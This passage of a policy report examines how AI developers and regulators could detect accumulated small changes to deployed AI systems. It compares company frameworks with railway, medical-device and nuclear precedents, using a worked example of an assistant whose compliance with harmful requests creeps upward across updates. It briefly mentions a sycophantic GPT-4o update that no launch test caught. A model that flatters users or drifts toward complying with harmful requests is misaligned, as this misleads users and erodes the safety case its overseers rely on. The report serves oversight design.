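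Developers must also review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. Normally every quarter, they must send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use. In the January-to-March case, a summary would be due at about the time the changes had become substantial. But developers only have to summarize their assessments, without the underlying data, and a company that had not reassessed the changed system might have little new to report. The annual review that both laws require covers the framework rather than any model.

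California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That total is cumulative and includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and other material modifications, so a developer cannot avoid the law by dividing training into stages. The law does not use a cumulative count to determine when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

### Company frameworks

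Anthropic's October 2024 policy explicitly required the company to compare each model with the last one that had undergone a comprehensive assessment. The company had to do a new assessment if effective compute had increased fourfold, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated. Effective compute combines the amount of computing power with improvements in how efficiently developers use it.

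The first condition would catch a series of modest improvements. If each new model had 1.5 times the effective compute of its predecessor, no single step would approach a factor of four, but the fourth new model would have about 5.1 times the original amount. The second condition did not require measuring change. Anthropic counted the six months in calendar time because it had no good way to estimate how much the improvements added. The rule is crude, but a developer cannot miss the trigger by testing too little or choosing the wrong test. The assistant in the twelve-update example would probably never have met the compute condition, since its refusals weakened without any large gain in ability. With monthly updates, it would have met the time condition after the sixth update, when its compliance rate was 2.8%.

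When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it committed to publishing risk reports every three to six months. These reports are due whether or not any change passes a threshold, so a report covers all the accumulated changes if it examines the models as they stand on the day. The schedule limits the time between examinations but not how much the models can change in that time. It also doesn't specify what the company does if the accumulated change is large, which depends on the standard of acceptance.

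Google DeepMind and OpenAI also began with numerical triggers. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, called for evaluations at every doubling of effective compute. In its first framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies later relied more on judgement.

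OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers a significant change in how people can use an existing model, if the change means that the existing reports on capabilities and safeguards no longer reasonably apply. That condition is anchored to the reports from the last assessment, but it applies only to changes that are already significant. For incremental updates, OpenAI looks for "unexpectedly significant" increases in capability. A long series of small, expected increases would not obviously qualify, however large the total.

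The framework also tracks only abilities that could contribute to severe harm in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that improve themselves. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of the same month would not have counted as a large change in any of these areas.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires a risk assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, and again for later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. It does not specify whether the increase is measured from the previous version or from the last one assessed. If twelve updates each improve performance by 3%, the company could call each increase over the previous version immaterial, even though the total increase since the last assessment would be 43%.

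## Building a trigger that counts accumulated change

Most current AI rules let the developer choose which version to compare a change against. Regulators of European railways, US medical devices and US nuclear plants also allow small changes without a full review, so they had to decide years ago which version to use for the comparison. Their answers differ and each has gaps, but several can be adapted to AI systems and tested on the twelve-update example.

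### A log of every change

The other options all depend on a log, because no one can count unrecorded changes. For an AI system, the log would list each change to the weights, system prompt, filters, tools, retrieval, routing, computing budget and permitted uses. Each entry would give the date, the test results and the reason for calling the change small. For agents, Nannini and colleagues recommend an exhaustive inventory of external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people affected. An agent can become more dangerous when someone connects it to a payment system, even if its model never changes.

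EU law already requires railways to keep records of this kind. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013*, a company that proposes a change affecting safety must normally decide whether the change is significant. If it is not, the company can skip the regulation's formal risk process but must keep documents that justify the decision. The rule covers operational and organizational changes as well as technical ones. An AI log built on the same principle would record a hospital's decision to act on a program's output without a doctor's review.

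*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a "Model and System Dossier" for the US government's own AI systems, which would document each system's purpose, evaluations, monitoring and versions. A court could use the dossier to compare the current version with the one the agency originally evaluated. A separate trigger would determine when an update amounts to amending the rule the system applies, and the agency would then have to go through a new legal procedure.

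A log doesn't trigger anything by itself, and it can leave out the changes that accumulate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts industry guidance under which a plant operator need not count an increase in accident frequency if it is too small or uncertain to establish. This is sensible for one change, but with 1,000 test requests per version, none of the twelve rises in the assistant's compliance rate can be distinguished from chance, so a log that followed this guidance would contain twelve entries of "no increase". The developer should record the measured figure even when it could be noise.

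### Matching the log to the model in use

Outsiders also need to know which logged version they are using. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored the public documentation of nine companies that offer their own AI models through an API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model. The companies earned 44% of the available points on average, with OpenAI scoring highest and Meta lowest. Seven published quantitative safety results, and six compared the safety of successive versions. But none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one described in a safety evaluation.

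Part of the problem is how companies name their models. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not specify which dated API version, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", produced them. Anthropic came closest to solving this, because it names a fixed version and says it ran its evaluations on the final release. Even so, a customer cannot check that the weights, system prompt and filters in use match the ones Anthropic tested.

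A name can also stay the same while the model behind it changes. DeepSeek has offered a model called "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, and over nineteen months the name covered ten documented releases. A customer who assessed the model at the start and then compared each month's answers with the previous month's would be making stepwise comparisons, perhaps without realizing that the model had been replaced. For an anchored comparison, the customer would need answers saved from the original assessment.

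Better identification is technically possible. The hosting service Replicate labels each deployment with a content hash, a code computed from the files, and keeps older versions available. An evaluator who records the hash can later confirm that the deployed files match the ones tested.

The study covers only what companies make public, so a low score doesn't mean a company lacks internal records. One person scored the companies, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores. Independent tests could fill some of the gaps, but six of the nine companies have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read as doing so. Abraham and Bucknall therefore want legal protection for good-faith testing.

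### Comparing with the last assessed version

The clearest precedent for anchored comparison comes from medical devices. Before selling many kinds of device in the US, a manufacturer must file a notification called a 510(k), which shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Under FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), a manufacturer may make several changes without filing again, but each time it should compare the modified device with the version in its most recently cleared 510(k). It should file a new 510(k) once the "cumulative effect of individual changes" could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA recommended the same baseline in 1997.

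The FDA also recommends assessing simultaneous changes both separately and together, which addresses the problem of untested combinations, such as a new filter and a new tool. When the manufacturer files, it should also describe earlier changes that didn't require a filing, if they concern things the original 510(k) would have covered. For example, the application should include a reworded warning on the label, but usually not a different resistor on a circuit board. The guidance is not binding, and the FDA covers software changes in a separate document.

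Anchored comparison needs results from the same tests on the assistant's assessed version and its current one. With exact measurements, it triggers a reassessment at the fourth update. With 1,000 requests per version, the measured rise has about a 64% chance of reaching 1.0 point at the fourth update and about a 90% chance at the sixth. If nothing had changed, a given release would have about a 1% chance of setting off a false alarm.

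After a reassessment, the new baseline should be the version the assessors examined, unless the developer stops updating until they finish. Reassessments are slow. The external review of DeepMind's safety case, for example, took three months. Suppose the assistant's fourth update triggers a review of that length while monthly updates continue. When the review ends, the assessors have examined version 4, with a compliance rate of 2.2%, but users have version 7, with a rate of 3.1%. If version 4 becomes the baseline, the next trigger comes at the eighth update. If the developer makes version 7 the baseline instead, the next trigger comes at the eleventh, and nobody ever compares the three updates released during the review with an examined version.

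Even a correct reset can allow drift from one assessment to the next. A manufacturer filing a new 510(k) has to show equivalence to a device already on the market, which may be its own previous model. Each cleared device could then differ slightly from the last, much as bio-creep can occur over a series of properly conducted drug trials.

### A budget for change

Another approach gives the developer a fixed allowance that every change reduces. US nuclear regulation has a version of this in section 50.59 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR), which lets operators change a plant without prior approval unless the change meets one of several criteria. One criterion is a "more than minimal" increase in the radiation dose people would receive in an accident. The NRC (1999) decided that an increase is minimal if it uses no more than 10% of the remaining margin between the current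 calculated dose and the legal limit. For some accidents, the new dose also may not exceed a guideline value below the legal limit without review.

Consider an accident with a calculated thyroid dose of 25 rem, a limit of 300 rem and no lower guideline. The margin is 275 rem, so one change may add up to 27.5 rem. The next may then add at most 24.75 rem, and so on. If the operator used the full allowance every time, the margin left after n changes would be

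275 × 0.9ⁿ.

After twelve changes, the calculated dose would have risen to about 222 rem, leaving a margin of about 78 rem. That is a large total for a series of "minimal" increases. But the dose can never pass 300 rem, even though the NRC compares each change with the existing plant rather than the plant as first licensed. Comparing each change with the current system can therefore limit the total if the allowance shrinks as the system approaches a fixed limit.

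The shrinking allowance matters most near the limit. In one of the NRC's examples, a change to a ventilation system would raise the dose to control-room staff from 4.0 to 4.5 rem, against a limit of 5 rem. The operator could add only 0.1 rem without approval, so the change would need a review even though 4.5 rem is within the limit.

A limit set as a percentage of the *current* value, by contrast, does not cap the total change. An example from industry guidance quoted by the Nuclear Energy Institute (2020) treats a rise of up to 10% in accident frequency as minimal. Twelve such rises would multiply the frequency by 3.1. The NRC does require each type of accident to stay within its original frequency class, such as events not expected during the life of the plant, but it acknowledges that these classes may be broad.

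Some commenters worried that the margin rule can penalize improvements, because an operator who lowered the dose might need approval for a later increase that wouldn't otherwise have needed it. For example, going from 50 to 60 rem uses 10 of the 25 rem allowed under a 300-rem limit. If the operator first reduces the dose to 30 rem, a later rise to 60 rem is a 30-rem increase, which exceeds the new allowance of 27 rem even though the final dose is the same. Anchored comparison avoids this, but it also lets the developer undo the whole improvement without a reassessment.

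Suppose the assistant's maximum acceptable compliance rate is 5%. The margin starts at 4.0 points, and each update may use up to a tenth of what remains, or 0.4 points at first. If each update adds 0.3 points, the allowance falls to 0.31 points by the fourth update and 0.28 by the fifth, so the fifth triggers a reassessment. Splitting each update in two would delay the reassessment until the rate reached about 3.5%, but no amount of splitting could take the rate past 5% without one.

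A developer could also add up all movement, up or down, and reassess when the sum reaches 1.0 point. This would reveal a system that keeps changing even when the changes cancel out. But it works badly when tests are noisy, because errors in either direction add to the sum. With 1,000 requests per version, two tests of an assistant whose true rate stays at 1.0% differ by 0.36 points on average, so an unchanged assistant would trigger a reassessment in about three releases.

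Assigning a fixed number of points to each type of change avoids the noise. A developer might set a limit of 10 points and count 3 for retraining the model, 2 for adding a tool and 1 for editing the system prompt. Four retrainings would exceed the limit, whatever the tests found. But the points would be a crude measure of a change's effect. Anthropic's short-lived instruction to make Claude Code's answers shorter was only a prompt edit, yet it contributed to a drop in code quality.

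Nuclear operators may soon be able to compare different kinds of change on a common scale. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in 2026, would let them use calculations of the whole plant's risk, such as the expected frequency of core damage, to show that an increase in accident frequency or equipment failure is minimal. They would also have to preserve safety margins and backup protections. AI developers have no comparable calculation that expresses the risk from a new tool and a revised filter in the same unit.

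The developer can also agree on the allowance in advance. The FDA's predetermined change control plans let manufacturers release certain updates without a fresh review. They grew out of a 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. Under that proposal, updates would have to meet performance objectives set beforehand and follow an agreed procedure for changing and testing the software. As with changes planned under the EU AI Act, this limits the total decline in performance only if the objective is a fixed level rather than a permitted decline per update.

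### Counting altered characteristics

Many important changes have no natural measure, so the aviation committee's draft test for substantial change counts how many of five characteristics differ from a reference design. An AI developer could similarly count how many of the eight parts of the system tracked in its log have changed materially since the last assessment, and reassess when the count reaches three. This would trigger a reassessment of an assistant that gains a new tool, a new filter and a new use, even if its score on every existing test stays the same.

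The weakness is that each part counts only once. If all twelve updates retrain the weights, the count stays at one and never triggers a reassessment. If a developer works on every part at once, the count might reach three within weeks with little real change. The count also depends heavily on what "materially" means for each part, and the developer has to compare that part with its assessed version, or small changes will again add up without being counted.

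European railways rely on judgement instead of a fixed number. The European Commission requires the company to consider six criteria:

- how bad a credible worst-case failure would be
- how novel the change is, for the industry or the company
- how complex it is
- whether the company would be unable to monitor it and intervene
- whether the company would be unable to reverse it
- "additionality", which means taking into account recent safety-related changes that it judged not to be significant

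Under the regulation's preamble, the company should consider all safety-related changes to the same part of the system since the regulation took effect or since the company last carried out the formal risk process, whichever is later. Changes don't drop out of the count with age. The count resets when the company repeats the formal process, which is a fairly strong safeguard because it includes an independent assessment.

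The Office of Rail and Road, Britain's rail regulator, explains the additionality criterion in *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024). The guidance suggests considering additionality first because it determines the scope of the change under assessment. It also states that a company may not split a significant change into smaller ones to avoid the process. If other recent changes affect safety, the company must apply the test of significance to all the changes together.

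But the regulation sets no thresholds, so two engineers could reach different conclusions about the same series of changes. Counting only changes to the same part of the system would also be risky for AI, where a revised filter and a new tool may be harmless separately but dangerous together. Responsibility can also pass from one organization to another. Once a manufacturer puts a train on the market, the Office of Rail and Road regards the manufacturer's change as complete. The operator that wants to use the train then proposes a new change and need not repeat the manufacturer's assessment. If AI suppliers and their customers worked this way, somebody would have to pass on the log. Otherwise, each would count only its own changes.

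The criterion on reversal applies particularly well to AI. A developer can usually undo a prompt edit in minutes, but may be unable to undo a model change if the supplier has withdrawn the old model. The same measured difference therefore deserves more scrutiny when it comes from a model change.

### A time limit

A time limit needs only the date of the last reassessment. With a six-month limit, as in Anthropic's 2024 policy, and monthly updates, the assistant would be reassessed at the sixth update. This is later than under anchored comparison, but it would happen even if nobody had thought to test for harmful compliance. A time limit is therefore useful against failures like the sycophancy in GPT-4o, which no launch test measured, and against changes in how people use an unchanged system.

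However, the time limit doesn't restrict how much the system can change. If the developer released an update every week and each raised the rate by 0.3 points, 26 updates would bring it to 8.8% before the six months were over. A time limit therefore works best as a backstop to another trigger, with a reassessment required as soon as either is reached. Only a full reassessment should restart the clock, because otherwise a developer could use brief checks to postpone it indefinitely.

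### An independent classifier

Under each of these options, somebody still has to decide what counts as a material change, which tests to run and whether an unusual result matters. The developer knows the system best but also bears the cost of a reassessment.

Under the railway rules, independent scrutiny comes too late to solve this problem. Once a company has classified a change as significant, an assessment body examines how the company managed the risks. This body may be part of the company if it meets the requirements for independence and competence. The Office of Rail and Road explains that the body cannot question the company's decision about whether the change is significant. If the company decides the change is not significant, the regulation does not require an independent assessor to look at it. The regulator may check how the company reached its decision, which is one reason the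 company has to document it.

An outside auditor, a regulator or a company team with no role in the launch could classify changes to an AI system. Whoever does this would need the complete log, access to the assessed and current versions, and the power to require a reassessment. The 737 MAX shows why access matters as much as power. The FAA could overrule Boeing's classifications but knew too little about how MCAS had changed.

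Reviewing every classification would be expensive, so an auditor might examine a random sample. If it checked one in ten, it would have a 72% chance of seeing at least one of the assistant's twelve updates. But it would probably agree with the developer that a rise of 0.3 points was small. To find the problem, the auditor has to ask, for each update it checks, how much the system has changed since its last full assessment.

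Independent reviewers can get used to accumulated change too. NASA's senior reviewers didn't work on the booster joints, but they relied on the engineers who did and accepted much of their reasoning.

### Abraham and Bucknall's three triggers

Abraham and Bucknall propose triggers for changes made after a model's release, and leave their thresholds as illustrations for regulators to develop:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must do |
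|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift in benchmark results, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the model again in full |
| Drift | A large enough shift in the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts | Update its documentation |
| Component | Any change to the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer (which divides text into units for the model) | Disclose the change within a fixed period |

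The proposal does not specify the baseline for the capability trigger. The trigger applies when "a change" produces a large enough shift, which most naturally means judging each change separately. On this reading, with a threshold of 1.0 point, the twelve-update example never leads to a new evaluation. If the company measured the shift from the last fully evaluated version, the trigger would apply at the fourth update. Specifying that baseline would require only a small addition to the text and would fit Abraham and Bucknall's aim of tying evaluations to particular versions.

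The drift trigger can more easily be read as measuring change from a fixed starting point, because it concerns how a model's behaviour changes while its name stays the same. A regulator could require companies to save answers from the first release under each name and compare every later release with them. For "deepseek-chat", this would count all the changes across ten releases, whereas comparing each release only with the previous one would restart the count each time. Even then, the trigger would lead only to updated documentation.

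The company must disclose any change to a listed component, however small. But the list of components leaves out the model's weights, which come under the capability and drift triggers instead. If the assistant's twelve updates are all light retraining, and each falls below both thresholds, the company need not disclose, document or reassess any of them. Adding the weights to the list would at least produce a complete log, which an auditor could use for an anchored comparison.

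### A fixed limit on acceptable risk

The table shows how the main options work in the twelve-update example, assuming that the tests are exact and that each monthly update retrains the weights.

| Rule | First reassessment | Compliance rate by then | What resets the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise comparison, 1.0 point | None | 4.6% after the last update | Every release |
| Anchored comparison, 1.0 point | Update 4 | 2.2% | A reassessment |
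| One tenth of the margin below 5% | Update 5 | 2.5% | Every release, but the 5% stays fixed |
| 10 units of budget, 3 per retraining | Update 4 | 2.2% | A reassessment |
| Three of eight parts altered | None | 4.6% after the last update | A reassessment |
| Six months | Update 6 | 2.8% | A reassessment |
| Fixed maximum of 2% | Update 4 | 2.2% | Nothing |

Most of these rules determine only when assessors look at the system. If they accept the current rate each time, the rate still reaches 4.6%, whether they reassess at updates 4, 8 and 12 under anchored comparison or at updates 6 and 12 under the six-month limit. A developer that wants to limit the total change also needs a maximum that stays fixed when the baseline changes.

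The developer has to check this maximum at every release, not only during reassessments. Suppose the maximum is 2%, the assistant fails its first reassessment at 2.2%, and the developer brings the rate down to 1.5%. The assessors approve this version as the new baseline. If the rate then rises by 0.3 points per update again, it passes 2% at the second update, but the anchored trigger doesn't require a reassessment until the fourth, when the rate is 2.7%.

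A maximum can't replace the anchored comparison either. If the compliance rate rose from 0.1% to 1.9%, it would still be under a maximum of 2%, but the assistant would comply with harmful requests nineteen times as often. Something important has changed, and other parts of the safety case may no longer hold. Many properties, such as how effective human oversight is, also have no agreed maximum.

There may be good reason to raise the maximum later, for instance if better evidence shows that most of the requests in the test could do little harm. But the people deciding on the current release shouldn't be able to raise it as part of that decision. If they can, the standard may drift as NASA's did, with people using each accepted result to justify accepting the next.

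### False alarms and cost

False alarms multiply when a developer tracks many measures. With 20 independent measures, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm at every monthly release, an unchanged system would set off about two false alarms a year. The developer can reduce this by repeating the test with a larger sample before starting a full reassessment. With 20,000 fresh requests for each version, the repeat test would have about a 95% chance of confirming a real rise of 1.2 points, while an unchanged assistant would almost never exceed the threshold. The developer should decide on the number of repeats in advance, because otherwise it could keep testing until one result fell below the threshold.

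If every reassessment took four person-months, as the external review of DeepMind's safety case did, reviewing all twelve monthly updates would take 48 person-months. Anchored comparison would need 12 for its three reassessments, and the six-month limit would need 8 for two. These figures exclude routine testing and the work of examining more than one kind of harm. A developer could save effort by re-examining only the claims that a change affects, but might miss slow changes elsewhere.

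Nuclear regulation once had something close to a zero threshold. Before 1999, section 50.59 required approval if a change might increase the probability of an accident at all. The NRC found that a strict reading of this rule significantly burdened operators without clear safety benefits, and relaxed it to allow minimal increases. AI companies would have similar objections to a very sensitive trigger. Abraham and Bucknall expect them to resist even numerical thresholds, which would raise compliance costs, expose them to more audits and reduce their freedom to make unannounced changes.

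### Delayed safety fixes

A trigger can also delay changes that make a system safer. The FDA requires a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, for better or worse. Under its guidance, a change intended to significantly improve safety is likely to require one, and the manufacturer may not sell the changed device until the FDA clears it. If attackers have found a way around an AI system's filters, waiting three months for a reassessment could do more harm than deploying an imperfect fix.

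The developer could instead release an urgent fix after a short test and complete the reassessment later. The fix should still be logged and count towards the total, because safety measures can also introduce problems. NASA's stronger leak test was a safety measure, yet damage to the boosters' nozzle joints became more common as the test pressure rose. A filter that blocks more harmful requests may also refuse more harmless ones, or lead users to switch to a product with weaker safeguards. An exemption also gives developers a reason to describe ordinary updates as safety fixes, so it should expire unless the reassessment is completed by a set date.

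### Optimizing for the test

If a test determines whether a developer faces an expensive reassessment, the developer has a reason to keep the test results steady, for instance by fixing only the failures that the test reveals. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that any threshold creates this incentive. They suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use private ones, though they expect this to reduce the problem rather than eliminate it.

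Anchored comparison is harder when the tests change. If the assessed version complied with 1.0% of the old requests and the current version complies with 2.5% of a new set, the new requests may just be harder to refuse. The developer can find out only by running the assessed version on the new set too, so it has to keep that version working, with its system prompt, filters and tools, until the next full assessment replaces it. A company that rents its model can't do this alone, so its contract would need to guarantee access to the assessed version for that long. If the supplier withdraws the version anyway, the company can no longer use new tests to measure how far the system has changed since the assessment, which is a good reason to treat the withdrawal as a trigger.
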